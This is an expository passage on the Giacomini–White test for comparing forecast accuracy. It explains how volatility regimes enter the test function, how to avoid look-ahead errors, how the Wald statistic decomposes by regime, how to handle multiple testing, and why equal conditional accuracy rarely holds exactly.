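The test rejects in about 5% of large samples, even though x predicts which forecast is likely to be more accurate. Adding x² to h lets the test detect this, because the mean of x²d is 0.5(3 − 1) = 1 rather than zero. Failing to reject is therefore evidence only about the variables in h, in the form in which they enter.

Including every variable that might matter can reduce the test's power, because each additional variable raises the critical value. Suppose that a test with one relevant variable and 500 forecasts has 80% power at the 5% level. Now add four irrelevant variables whose products with the loss difference are uncorrelated with the first variable's product. Under the large-sample approximation, the test needs about 820 forecasts for the same power, or about 1,030 with nine irrelevant variables.

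Giacomini and White call the free choice of h both a shortcoming and an advantage. The advantage is that the researcher can concentrate the test's power where it matters. They point to methods by Herman Bierens and by Maxwell Stinchcombe and White that can detect any departure from the null, given enough data. They also suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings, to identify which elements of h caused a rejection. The critical values are valid only if the researcher chose h without first searching for variables that happened to fit the loss differentials.

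### Two tests with the same name

With h = 1, multiplying the loss differential by h leaves it unchanged, so the test compares average losses. The 2006 article covers both this t-test of whether the mean loss differential is zero and the Wald test with several variables in h, so "the Giacomini–White test" can mean either.

The t-test uses the same formula as the Diebold–Mariano test, but Giacomini and White apply it to forecasts that include estimation error. Both the unconditional and conditional versions of their test allow for this error. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* mistakenly attributes that feature to conditioning.

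With a constant h, the null under test may be conditional or unconditional, and the choice of variance estimator depends on which it is. Under the conditional null, one-step differentials are serially uncorrelated, so the simple variance is enough. The unconditional null requires only that their mean is zero. They may still be correlated, because neighbouring forecasts from a rolling window of 25 days share 24 days of data and hence most of their estimation error. McCracken shows that this correlation can extend over 24 days even for one-day forecasts. The unconditional test therefore needs a HAC estimator at every horizon. Zhu and Timmermann simulated an unconditional null with skewed shocks, a window of three observations and 20,000 forecasts. At a nominal 5% level, the test rejected in 24% of samples with the simple variance and in 7% with a Newey–West estimator.

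A more basic failure can occur when forecasters estimate their parameters only once, on the first m observations, as the 2006 article allows. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which this fixed window makes the unconditional statistic grow without limit even though the null is true.

In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.2 and a window of 25, A and B tie only on average over all the estimates A might have obtained. With a fixed window, A obtains a single estimate, which determines which forecast has the lower expected loss on every later day. More forecasts make this difference easier to detect and do not average it out. In McCracken's 2019 simulations of this set-up, the nominal 5% test rejected in 15% of samples with 25 forecasts and in 70% with 1,000. The conditional test does not have this problem, because its null rules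 out any lasting advantage from a particular estimate.

Shin describes a compromise for exploratory work, which is to regress the loss differential on a constant and a variable such as a recession indicator, then jointly test both coefficients using a HAC estimator that is not cut off at τ − 1. The null is only that the loss differential and its product with the variable both average zero, which places no restriction on the rest of the information set. This is weaker than the conditional null, which is so strict that it may never hold exactly. Readers therefore need to know the test function, variance estimator and estimation window to tell which hypothesis a published "Giacomini–White test" addresses.

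## How does a volatility regime enter the test?

A volatility regime enters the Giacomini–White test through the test function. The simplest choice is hₜ = (1, Sₜ), where Sₜ = 1 if volatility is high at the time of forecasting and 0 otherwise. Like any element of the test function, Sₜ must belong to the information set Fₜ.

### Building the regime variable

An indicator needs a volatility measure and a threshold. For one-day forecasts, a researcher might set S = 1 if the VIX closed above 25 on the day before the outcome. The threshold can be a round number from earlier research or a percentile of data that precede the first forecast. It can also move, such as the 80th percentile of the latest 1,000 closing values. A moving threshold suits a market whose volatility level drifts, although "high" then means high relative to the last four years.

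Realised volatility, a backward-looking measure, can replace the VIX. Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018), in *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, used both backward-looking and forward-looking measures to study when economic models beat a simple benchmark for US industrial production and inflation. Their forward-looking measure was the VXO, an index closely related to the VIX but with a longer history.

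For longer horizons, S must describe volatility on the date of the forecast. For a forecast made ten days ahead, S cannot use volatility from the day before the outcome.

A continuous measure, as in h = (1, log VIX), avoids the threshold. Whether it has more power than an indicator depends on how relative accuracy varies with volatility. Suppose that log VIX is normally distributed and that the expected loss differential rises linearly with it. An indicator for the top fifth of days has a correlation of 0.70 with log VIX, so it captures about half (0.70²) of the variation in the expected differential. A researcher using the indicator therefore needs roughly twice as many forecasts to detect the relation. Conversely, if the expected differential jumps at the 80th percentile and is flat elsewhere, a linear function of log VIX captures only about half of its variation.

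The regime variable can also be a probability from a Markov-switching model, which assumes that the market moves between unobserved states with different return variances. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (Lee, 2026) describes two steps for computing this probability without later data. The first step uses the chances of switching between states to turn today's probability into a prediction for tomorrow. The second updates that prediction once tomorrow's return is known.

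For example, let returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 2% in turbulent ones. The chance of moving from calm to turbulence is 0.0125 a day, and the chance of staying in turbulence is 0.95, so that 20% of days are turbulent in the long run. If the probability of turbulence is 0.10 after Monday's close, the prediction for Tuesday is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.0125 = 0.106.

On Tuesday the market falls 3%. If returns are normally distributed within each regime, the density of such a return is 14.6 times as high in turbulence as in calm, so by Bayes' rule the probability of turbulence rises to 0.63. This is Tuesday's filtered probability, which a researcher can use for Wednesday's forecasts.

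### Look-ahead errors

Most software for these models also reports a smoothed probability, which is calculated for each day from the whole sample. In the example, Tuesday's fall makes it more likely that turbulence had already begun on Monday. With data up to Tuesday, the smoothed probability for Monday is 0.57, compared with a filtered probability of 0.10. A cutoff of 0.5 would then give S = 1 for the forecasts of Tuesday's volatility, based on information the forecaster did not have on Monday evening.

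Lee points out that a filtered probability can also contain later information if the model's parameters, or the scaling of its data, come from the full evaluation period. Lee therefore estimates both on data from before each block of forecasts. Full-sample percentiles are a simpler case of the same error, because nobody can know which days are in the most volatile fifth of a sample until the sample is complete.

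Classifying each day by its own volatility is more damaging. Suppose that the realised variance is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently each day, and that A always forecasts 1 and B always forecasts 2. Nothing known beforehand predicts which forecast will be better, so the conditional null is true. But if S is 1 on days when the variance turns out to be 2, and 0 otherwise, the squared-error differential is +1 whenever S = 1 and −1 whenever S = 0. With 500 forecasts, T is 500, its maximum. If S were based on the previous day's variance, the test would reject in only about 5% of samples. The same effect occurs in a milder form with real forecasts, because the higher of two variance forecasts has the smaller squared error whenever the outcome exceeds their midpoint.

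The time of day also limits which data a forecaster can use. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* describes models estimated before 3:55 p.m. New York time, and leaves that day's realised variance out of the estimation data because nobody knows it until after the close. The same cutoff applies to S, so a forecaster who works before the close cannot use that day's closing VIX.

In macroeconomic research, the usual regimes are recessions and expansions, which a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates for the United States. Fossati (2018), in *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework*, lists eight studies that use these dates to compare forecasts. But according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*, the committee announced the six recessions since 1980 between four and 12 months after they began,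 and announced their ends between eight and 21 months after they occurred. The average recession since 1945 has lasted 10.3 months, according to NBER, so a recession can be over before the committee announces that it has begun, as happened in 1991 and 2020.

Comparing forecasts by NBER dates can still describe when each one did well, but it cannot show that a forecaster could have anticipated this, especially because the NBER committee dates recessions partly from the kind of data the models were trying to forecast. Granziera and Sekhposyan therefore add two timelier indicators. One equals 1 when industrial production has fallen on average over the previous six months, and the other equals 1 when unemployment was above 6% in the previous month. Both have very low correlations with their other conditioning variables, and those of the unemployment indicator are even negative, so a timely substitute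 may measure something different from the regime it replaces.

Recession probabilities need the same care. Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger publish a smoothed series, *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities* (Chauvet and Piger, 2025), on FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. On 1 October 2025, they put the probability for August at 0.96%. By 30 December, they had lowered it to 0.70% and the figure for July from 0.64% to 0.32%. Revisions this small would not change any month's regime, but the smoothed series also hides how uncertain the past looked at the time. Chauvet explained in a letter quoted in Pragcap's *clarifying the recession probability indicator* that the real-time probabilities are very noisy and that smoothing removes their past kinks.

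FRED also carries a recession index by James Hamilton that he never revises. Each value relies on GDP data for the following quarter, so a researcher has to date it by its publication. Under Hamilton's rule, a recession begins when the index rises above 67% and ends when it falls below 33%. A volatility indicator could also use two thresholds, for instance by switching on when the VIX rises above 25 and off when it falls below 20. The regime would then not switch back and forth when the VIX hovers around a single threshold.

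A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the one that gives a rejection also invalidates the test, even if S uses no later data. With VIX thresholds of 20, 25 and 30, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection can be as high as 15%, depending on how much the three indicators overlap. Tests that estimate an unknown threshold exist, but they require larger critical values.

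The same concern applies to searches over models and volatility measures. Granziera and Sekhposyan compared 117 models with their benchmark. When they corrected for the number of tests, rejections became much rarer, but the conditional test still rejected far more often than the unconditional one. They also combined several indicators into a first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much of the indicators' joint variation as possible. This leaves one variable to test instead of many, but for a strict test the weights must also come from past data.

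### The Wald statistic by regime

When S is an indicator, the one-step Wald statistic has a simple form. Let D₁ be the sum of the loss differentials on days with S = 1 and Q₁ the sum of their squares, and let D₀ and Q₀ be the same sums for days with S = 0. Then

T = D₁²/Q₁ + D₀²/Q₀.

This follows from replacing the test function (1, S) with (S, 1 − S). Each pair is an invertible linear transformation of the other, so T does not change. If a matrix A transforms h, the mean products become AZ̄ and their estimated variance matrix becomes AΩ̂A′, and A cancels out of the formula. Each new element is nonzero in only one regime, and no day belongs to both, so the cross-product of the two elements is always zero. The variance matrix is therefore diagonal, with entries Q₁/n and Q₀/n, and the mean products are D₁/n and D₀/n. Squaring each mean, dividing it by its diagonal entry and multiplying by n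 gives the two terms above.

The running example has 100 high-volatility days and 400 calm ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each regime. The sum of squares in a regime is the number of days multiplied by the sum of the variance and the squared mean. For the high-volatility regime, which has a mean of 0.40, this is 100 × (1 + 0.40²) = 116.

| Regime | Days | Mean differential | Sum | Sum of squares | Contribution to T |
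|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High volatility | 100 | +0.40 | +40 | 116 | 13.8 |
| Calm | 400 | −0.10 | −40 | 404 | 4.0 |
| Total | 500 | 0 | 0 | 520 | 17.8 |

T is far above 5.99, the 5% critical value for two elements. Under the null, a value this large would occur about once in 7,000 samples. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for the same 500 days is zero because it adds the two sums before squaring and they cancel, whereas the Wald statistic squares each sum before adding.

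Each term is close to the squared t-statistic for its regime, which is 16 for high volatility and 4 for calm markets. Regressing the loss differential on a constant and S, then testing both coefficients with a heteroskedasticity-robust Wald test, gives 16 + 4 = 20.0. This test uses the spread around the regime means instead of around zero.

A regime contributes at most its number of days to T. A regime with a single day contributes exactly 1, however large the loss differential on that day. At the 5% level, a five-day crisis therefore could not produce a rejection without some contribution from the calm days.

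The test remains valid with an imperfect signal but has less power. Suppose a cruder indicator misses 25 of the 100 high-volatility days and wrongly flags 25 calm days. If the misclassified days are typical of their true regimes, the mean differential is about +0.28 on flagged days and −0.07 on the others, and T falls from 17.8 to 8.6.

The decomposition extends to any number of regimes that do not overlap. With low, medium and high volatility, T has three terms and the critical value is 7.81. The decomposition fails for forecasts several periods ahead because the HAC estimator then adds covariances between neighbouring days, including days in different regimes, so the variance matrix is no longer diagonal.

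### Three hypotheses about two regimes

A test with a regime indicator can address three null hypotheses. With h = (1, S), the null is that both regime means are zero. With h = S, the null is only that the high-volatility mean is zero, and T reduces to D₁²/Q₁. A researcher can also regress the loss differential on a constant and S and test only the slope. The slope is the difference between the regime means, so the null is that they are equal.

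The table shows the results of all three tests on four invented pairs of regime means. The numbers of days and the standard deviations come from the running example, and the slope test uses the robust variance.

| High-volatility mean | Calm mean | Both zero, h = (1, S) (critical value 5.99) | High-volatility mean zero, h = S (3.84) | Equal means, slope (3.84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.40 | −0.10 | 17.8 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
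| +0.40 | +0.40 | 69.0 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 15.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| +0.21 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

In the second row, B is better by the same amount in both regimes, so the slope is zero. In the third row, A is better only in calm markets. The test with h = S gives calm days no weight, and the difference between the regimes is too small for the slope test to detect. In the last row, B has a small lead in high volatility. Only the test with h = S rejects, because it has no second element to raise its critical value.

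A risk manager who cares only about turbulent markets has good reason to choose h = S, provided they choose it before seeing the results. The natural test for a general question about conditional accuracy is h = (1, S). The slope test suits someone who already accepts that one forecast may be better and wants to know whether its advantage depends on volatility.

Fossati makes a similar distinction for unobserved regimes. Accuracy is "equal and constant" if both means are zero, and constant if they are only equal to each other. Fossati attributes the null of constant accuracy to Luis Martins and Pierre Perron, who suggest testing it first. If the test rejects it, the researcher concludes that relative accuracy varies. Otherwise the researcher tests whether the average differential is zero, which in the second row of the table would reveal B's lead.

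These hypotheses are easy to confuse when reading regression output. The t-statistic on S tests whether the mean differential differs between the regimes, not whether it is zero in high volatility. In the running example, the intercept is −0.10 and the slope is +0.50, so the mean differential in high volatility is their sum, +0.40.

### Why volatility regimes need the robust variance

So far the loss differentials have had the same spread in both regimes. Under squared error this is unrealistic, since a variance forecast can miss by far more when the variance itself is large. Keep the regime means of the running example, but let the standard deviation in high volatility be 3 instead of 1. The sum of squares there rises from 116 to 100 × (9 + 0.16) = 916, and

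T = 40²/916 + 40²/404 = 1.7 + 4.0 = 5.7.

This is below 5.99, so the test no longer rejects.

The constant-variance shortcut uses the uncentred R² from a regression of the loss differential on h. The explained sum of squares is 100 × 0.40² + 400 × 0.10² = 20, and the total is 916 + 404 = 1,320. The shortcut therefore gives

500 × 20/1,320 = 7.6,

which appears to reject the null. The p-value is 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the robust test.

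The shortcut is wrong because it applies the average squared differential, 2.64, to every day, when the true figure is 9.16 in high volatility and 1.01 in calm markets. This error raises the contribution of the high-volatility days from 1.7 to 6.1 and lowers that of the calm days from 4.0 to 1.5. The evidence for A's lead in calm markets is stronger than the evidence for B's lead in high volatility, which is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, but a researcher who relied on the shortcut would conclude the reverse.

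With these standard deviations, the shortcut rejects a true null in about 20% of large samples at a nominal 5% level. The slope test has the same weakness. Its t-statistic is 2.8 with ordinary standard errors and 1.6 with robust ones. If the rare regime had the smaller spread, the joint shortcut would instead reject too infrequently.

A threefold difference in standard deviation is not extreme. When Fossati compared forecasts of US GDP growth, the estimated variance of the loss differential was nearly 14 times as large in one regime as in the other, so the standard deviation was 3.7 times as large. QLIKE should reduce the problem for volatility forecasts, because it is based on a ratio and does not automatically grow with the level of volatility. But relative errors may also vary more in a crisis, and the robust statistic is no harder to compute.

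### A procedure for one-step forecasts

1. Fix the two forecasting methods, the loss function and the time of day at which the forecaster makes the forecasts.
2. Choose the volatility measure, the threshold and the null hypothesis before looking at the loss differentials. Any percentile, scaling or model parameter behind S should come from data available at the time of each forecast.
3. Pair each value of S with the next loss differential. For a few dates, check by hand when the latest figure behind S became public.
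4. For each regime, record the number of days, the mean differential, the sum of the differentials and the sum of their squares.
5. Compute D₁²/Q₁ + D₀²/Q₀ and compare it with 5.99.
6. If the test rejects, compare each term with 3.84 and read the direction from the sign of the regime mean. With two regimes, this order keeps the chance of any false finding at about 5% in large samples, because a researcher looks at the separate terms only after the joint test has rejected. In the original running example both terms pass, at 13.8 and 4.0, so B is significantly better in high volatility and A in calm markets.
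7. Report the figures from step 4 even if the test does not reject, so that readers can see how large the differences were and how many days lie behind them.

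## What does it mean when the conditional and unconditional tests disagree?

In the running example, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero and the conditional statistic is 17.8. These results are compatible, because the two tests have different null hypotheses and different power. A researcher who runs both on the same forecasts can get four combinations:

| Unconditional test | Conditional test | What the results support | What to check next |
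|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | One forecast has the lower expected loss on average | Whether it leads in both regimes or only in one |
| Rejects | Does not reject | One forecast has the lower expected loss on average, often by a similar amount in both regimes | How precisely the data pin down each regime mean |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The expected loss differential is nonzero in at least one regime | Whether the regime means have opposite signs |
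| Does not reject | Does not reject | Neither test found a difference, which does not establish equal accuracy | How large a difference the sample could have revealed |

The second row can occur because the conditional test has less power here and can fail to reject a false null. The conditional null implies the unconditional one, so evidence against a zero average is also evidence against the conditional null, even when the Wald test does not reject.

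### Reading a conditional rejection

The Wald statistic does not depend on the signs of the regime means. In the running example it would still be 17.8 if the means were −0.40 and +0.10, which would reverse the recommendation, or +0.40 and +0.10, which would make B the better choice every day.

A researcher therefore has to look at the regime means and their confidence intervals. In the running example, the 95% interval is +0.20 to +0.60 in high volatility and −0.20 to just below zero in calm markets. B's lead in high volatility is well established, but A's lead in calm markets could be negligible. Each interval covers its true mean in 95% of samples, but both cover their true means in only about 90%.

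When only the conditional test rejects, relative accuracy may still be the same in both regimes. Suppose B leads by 0.13 in both, and the loss differentials have a standard deviation of 3 in high volatility and 1 in calm markets. The unconditional t-statistic is 1.8, which is not significant, but the conditional test's Wald statistic is 6.8, above the critical value of 5.99. The unconditional average gives high-volatility days the same weight as calm ones, whereas the Wald statistic scales each regime by its own variance, so the calm days contribute 6.6 of the 6.8. The slope test would correctly find no difference between the regimes.

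The size of the average loss difference in each regime matters as much as its statistical significance, especially since Zhu and Timmermann argue that the conditional null cannot hold for rolling-window forecasts.

### Two differences that are easy to miss

Now suppose B leads by 0.09 in both regimes, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The unconditional t-statistic is 0.09 × √500 = 2.0, with a p-value of 0.04. The Wald statistic is 4.0, with 0.8 from the high-volatility days and 3.2 from the calm days. Its p-value is 0.13, so only the unconditional test rejects.

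The two statistics provide almost the same evidence, since the square of 2.0 is also about 4. The conditional test allows for a difference between the regimes as well as a nonzero average, which raises the critical value from 3.84 to 5.99. Because the regime means are equal, allowing for that difference adds nothing to the statistic.

Both tests can miss a large lead in a rare regime. Suppose the signal S equals 1 on 25 of the 500 days, B leads by an average of 0.40 on those days, and the forecasts tie on average on the rest. The overall mean is 0.02 and the t-statistic is 0.45. The Wald statistic is 10²/29 = 3.4, also well short of its critical value of 5.99. Even with h = S, which ignores the other 475 days, the test statistic falls just short of its critical value of 3.84. The 95% t-interval for the mean on the 25 days runs from −0.01 to +0.81, so the data are consistent with no lead and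 with one twice the estimate.

With the same mean, the joint test would reject once the sample contained 44 such days, which would take about 880 days in total if they still made up 5% of the sample. The calculation also assumes that the researcher can identify these days in advance, which is harder when regimes are hidden and short-lived.

### When conditioning gains power

When the null is false, the Wald statistic approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. Its noncentrality parameter λ measures the departure from the null in units of sampling error, and the statistic's mean is λ plus the number of degrees of freedom. Econometricians compare power in large samples using "local" alternatives, whose departure from the null shrinks as the sample grows. Hoga and Dimitriadis, for example, use departures of size δ/√n, which keep λ stable.

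Let μ̄ be the average differential, μ₁ and μ₀ the means in high volatility and calm markets, p the share of high-volatility days and σ the common standard deviation. For h = (1, S),

λ = n·μ̄²/σ² + n·p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)²/σ².

The first term is the noncentrality parameter of the unconditional test. Conditioning adds the second term, which grows with the gap between the regimes, at the cost of one degree of freedom. The next table gives the approximate power of each test at the 5% level, with 100 high-volatility days, 400 calm days and σ = 1:

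| True high-volatility mean | True calm mean | λ, unconditional | λ, conditional | Power, unconditional | Power, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.09 | +0.09 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 52% | 42% |
| +0.20 | +0.10 | 7.2 | 8 | 77% | 72% |
| +0.30 | +0.05 | 5 | 10 | 61% | 82% |
| +0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 20 | 5% | 99% |

The third row shows that conditioning can increase power even if B is better in both regimes. For 80% power, an unconditional test needs a λ of 7.8 and a test with two degrees of freedom needs 9.6, so the second term of the formula has to add at least 1.8. When one day in five is turbulent, this happens if B's lead in high volatility is more than about 2.6 times its lead in calm markets.

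These figures are large-sample approximations, which simulations such as Chen and Lai's can check in shorter samples.

Splitting volatility into more regimes than necessary reduces the conditional test's power, as does adding any other irrelevant element to h. If B's lead is the same at every level of volatility and the unconditional test has 80% power, a conditional test on the same data has 71% power with two regimes, 64% with three and 43% with ten.

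The choice of variable can matter more than the number of variables. Many studies use h = (1, dₜ), a constant and the latest loss differential. If regimes persist, the latest differential contains some information about the current regime, but most of its variation is noise. If the regimes in the running example persist as in the Markov-switching example, where turbulence continues the next day with probability 0.95, neighbouring differentials have a covariance of only 0.0375 and a correlation of 0.036, so λ is about 500 × 0.036² = 0.65.

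The test with the lagged differential therefore has about 10% power, compared with 99% for the test with S. The first would need roughly 7,400 days, or 29 years of trading, to reach 80%. So a failure to reject with h = (1, dₜ) is almost no evidence against a difference between volatility regimes.

### Searching over regimes

Running both the unconditional and the conditional test at the 5% level, and reporting whichever rejects, raises the chance of a false rejection to about 7.5% in large samples when the conditional null is true. The increase is modest because the two statistics use much of the same information.

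The chance of at least one false rejection grows quickly with the number of choices. Three thresholds, two volatility measures and two loss functions give 12 conditional tests. If the tests were independent and each was run at the 5% level, that chance would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, although overlap between them lowers this figure.

Making these choices in advance avoids the problem without reducing the test's power. A researcher who has no regime variable in mind can use the first part of the sample to pick one and the rest to test it, although this leaves fewer observations for the test.

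The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy for someone who wants to report all 12 tests. It divides the 5% level by 12, which raises the critical value for h = (1, S) from 5.99 to 11.0. The running example's statistic of 17.8 is still well above this. But sample means of +0.30 and +0.05 would give a statistic of 9.2, which is significant in a single planned test (p = 0.01) but not after the correction (p = 0.12). Holm's method also limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%, and it never rejects less often than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/12, the next smallest with 5%/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

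Both corrections are conservative when the tests overlap heavily. For one-day forecasts, a simulation can account for the overlap. The researcher flips the signs of the loss differentials on randomly chosen days, using the same flips for all 12 tests, and records the largest of the 12 statistics. After several thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima is the critical value. The flips preserve the size of each day's differentials and the dates on which the regime indicators overlap, but remove any systematic lead one forecast has over another.

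Another option is to replace the separate threshold tests with one joint test. VIX thresholds of 20, 25 and 30 divide the days into four bands, and a joint test that all four means are zero has a critical value of 9.49. Three separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would each have a critical value of 8.19. The joint test is the better choice if relative accuracy changes at more than one threshold, because it combines the evidence from all the bands.

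### Volatility forecasts with and without intraday data

*Realized Stochastic Volatility Model with Skew-t Distributions* (Takahashi, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2024) applies both versions of the Giacomini–White test to the same volatility forecasts. It compares seven pairs of models for the Dow Jones Industrial Average and Japan's Nikkei 225. Both models in each pair treat volatility as an unobserved process and make the same assumption about the distribution of returns, but only one also uses realised volatility from intraday prices. Rolling windows of nearly 2,000 days produced about 600 one-day forecasts for each index, from May 2017 to September 2019.

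The model with intraday data had the lower average QLIKE loss in every pair, for both indices and under all four proxies for true volatility. For the Nikkei, the unconditional test rejected equal accuracy at the 1% level in all 28 comparisons. For the Dow, it did so at the 5% level for seven pairs with five-minute realised volatility as the proxy, six with the realised kernel, four with median realised volatility and none with bipower variation. The estimated gap in average loss also depended on the proxy. For the pair with normally distributed returns, it was 0.095 with five-minute realised volatility and 0.026 with bipower variation.

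In the Dow results from an earlier version of the study, the conditional test also rejected for the matched pairs, and the fitted regressions predicted a lower loss for the model with intraday data on more than 90% of days. This is the outcome in the first row of the four-outcome table, and conditioning would hardly have changed the choice of forecast. The cumulative losses are consistent with this, since the model's advantage built up over the whole period rather than in a few episodes.

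The result does not show whether the advantage depends on volatility, because Takahashi and colleagues used h = (1, dₜ). However, they repeated the comparison for 2020, when 72 of the Dow's 253 trading days had a realised volatility above the 95th percentile for 2012–2019. The Dow models with intraday data lost their advantage that year. Their losses ranged from 0.264 to 0.289, compared with 0.258 to 0.276 for the models without it, and no difference within a pair was significant. For the Nikkei, the models with intraday data kept their advantage, but it was smaller.

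The Dow reversal partly reflects the main specification's assumption that log realised volatility moves one for one with log true volatility. When the researchers estimated this slope instead of fixing it at one, all six models with intraday data that they could compare had lower losses than their counterparts. The same change made most of the Nikkei forecasts worse. A regime comparison therefore applies to a particular specification and may not hold for a whole class of models.

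Forecasts of tail risk from the same models show the multiple-testing problem. Takahashi and colleagues scored joint forecasts of value at risk, the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% or 5% of days, and expected shortfall, the average loss on those days. Seven pairs, two indices and two risk levels gave 28 unconditional tests. Two rejected at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 1.4 rejections on average. If the tests were independent, two or more false rejections would occur about 41% of the time.

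The tail-risk results may also show a regime effect. At the 1% level for the Dow, all seven models with intraday data had higher average losses than their counterparts without it. Four of the seven also did worse than the simplest model without intraday data, and the difference arose in the volatile periods of February 2018 and the second half of 2019. A conditional test with a volatility indicator could check for this pattern, but it would need new data because the hypothesis came from these same losses.

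### Test functions and conclusions in other applied papers

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* also uses the lagged loss differential. This 2020 review set out best practices and came with a Python library that includes statistical tests. The lagged differential is a convenient default because it requires no data beyond the losses. A rejection then shows that past relative performance helps predict future relative performance, or that one forecast is better on average. Neither conclusion identifies a market condition in which a forecast does well.

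*Electricity Market Predictability* reports that machine-learning forecasts of Singapore's electricity prices gain most in economic expansions, volatile markets and periods of extreme geopolitical risk. The paper bases these claims on separate comparisons of forecast performance across regimes. It uses the Giacomini–White test only as a robustness check on the comparison with ordinary least squares, so a rejection in that test does not support the claims about regimes.

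The evidence for the individual regimes is uneven. Gains were significantly larger in rising electricity markets, at the 5% level, and in periods of rapid growth in night-time light, a proxy for GDP, at the 1% level. For geopolitical risk, the paper found little difference between periods when it was rising fast and other periods. With four regime variables, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The night-light result meets this standard, but the electricity result may not, since it is reported only as significant at the 5% level.

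*Opening the Black Box*, a thesis on estimating Singapore's GDP growth in real time, reports Wald statistics of about 21 to 29 and interprets them as significant superiority over the benchmarks. The evaluation covers only 26 quarters, from early 2017 to mid-2023. Giacomini and White's original formula cannot produce a statistic larger than the number of forecasts, so the highest values must come from a different variance estimate, such as one based on regression residuals. If the variance is constant, a residual-based statistic of 29 corresponds to about 14 under the original formula. The test would still reject at 14, but the difference shows how much the variance estimate matters in a sample this small.

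The models' errors were typically 40% to 60% smaller than the benchmarks', which shows the direction of the difference. Together with the Wald statistics, this supports a claim of better average accuracy, but not of superiority in every economic state. The p-values are also less reliable than they look, because the thesis re-estimates its models on an expanding window, which the original theory excludes, and tests models that an earlier procedure had already selected as superior. If that selection used the same 26 quarters, the p-values are too small.

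*Electricity Market Predictability* also uses an expanding window. Both studies' conclusions may still be correct, but the chi-squared critical values may not be valid for either.

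## Can equal conditional accuracy ever hold exactly?

The conditional null is so strict for two forecasts that differ that Zhu and Timmermann, as well as McCracken, doubt that economic data satisfy it often, if at all.

### The midpoint condition

Let a and b be the two forecasts, y the outcome and μ the conditional mean of y given Fₜ. The squared-error differential factorises as

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

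The forecaster knows a and b, so taking the conditional expectation only replaces y with μ:

E[d ∣ Fₜ] = (a − b)(a + b − 2μ).

If the forecasts differ, a − b is not zero, so the expected differential is zero only if μ = (a + b)/2, which means the conditional mean lies exactly halfway between the two forecasts.

Suppose A forecasts 1 and B forecasts 3. The null holds only if the outcome's conditional mean is 2, their midpoint. At a conditional mean of 2.1, B's expected squared error is 0.4 lower than A's, and at 1.9 it is 0.4 higher. For the null to hold tomorrow too, the conditional mean must again be halfway between the forecasts, even if they have changed.

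If the null were true, it would also mean that neither forecast is worth using on its own. The average of A and B would equal the conditional mean, which minimises expected squared error. In the example, forecasting 2 would reduce the expected loss by 1 compared with either A or B. Shin draws the related conclusion that if one forecast is unbiased, the other must be too.

QLIKE has a similar condition but a different tie point. If A forecasts 1 and B forecasts 3, the expected QLIKE differential is 2μ/3 − log 3, which is zero at μ ≈ 1.65. At a conditional mean of 1.8, A has the lower expected loss under squared error, but B has the lower expected loss under QLIKE. The QLIKE tie point is always below the midpoint of the two forecasts, where squared error ties, so two different variance forecasts cannot tie under both loss functions at once.

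Giacomini and White stated the midpoint condition in their 2003 working paper and used it to simulate data for which the null hypothesis was true. They computed two forecasts from a series based on US consumer prices, one a rolling average and the other an autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own past values. They generated outcomes equal to the midpoint of the two forecasts plus noise. This is a valid way to check a test's size, but real outcomes do not depend on the forecasts being compared.

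### Forecasts from rolling windows

Zhu and Timmermann used the condition to object to the test. A rolling-window forecast depends only on the last m observations, so the midpoint of two such forecasts does too. Under the null, the conditional mean equals the midpoint and must also depend only on those observations. The null is therefore false if older data would help predict the outcome. This holds for any estimation method, and even for forecasts with no estimated parameters.

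In many standard models, forecasters need the whole history of the series. In a moving-average model, for instance, each outcome includes part of the previous period's shock, and forecasters need that history to work out what the shock was. They also need it in models with unobserved components and in models where expected returns depend on GARCH volatility.

But the discrepancy behind this part of the objection can be very small. In a simple GARCH model, the conditional variance is a weighted sum of past squared returns, with weights that decline geometrically. If the weights fall by 5% a day, returns more than 250 days old carry less than three millionths of the total weight. The null is false for a 250-day window, but no realistic sample would be large enough to detect a violation from this source.

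Estimation error is a more serious obstacle. In the first section's example, A is the average of the last 25 outcomes, B is always zero and the true mean is 0.2. The midpoint of the two forecasts is half of A's, so it equals the true mean, as the null requires, only when A forecasts exactly 0.4. A's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2 and changes daily as observations enter and leave the window, while the true mean is constant.

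The same reasoning applies to an autoregression with q lags and independent shocks. The last q values determine the conditional mean, but the estimated coefficients also depend on older observations in the window, so the midpoint can vary while the conditional mean stays fixed. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that the null should fail whenever the window is longer than q and the forecaster uses a common method such as least squares.

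They also give two regression examples. In one, the outcome is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, and each forecaster uses only one of the predictors. If both know their coefficients exactly, the conditional mean is the sum of the two forecasts, but the null requires it to be half that sum. Both can be true only if the sum is zero. If the forecasters estimate their coefficients, the null requires the two forecasts to add up to exactly twice the true conditional mean at every date.

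The other example compares a regression on an intercept and a predictor with a smaller model that omits one of them. Zhu and Timmermann choose the parameters so that the two forecasts have the same total expected loss over the evaluation period. The unconditional null is then true, but the conditional null is false because past shocks affect the two forecasts differently.

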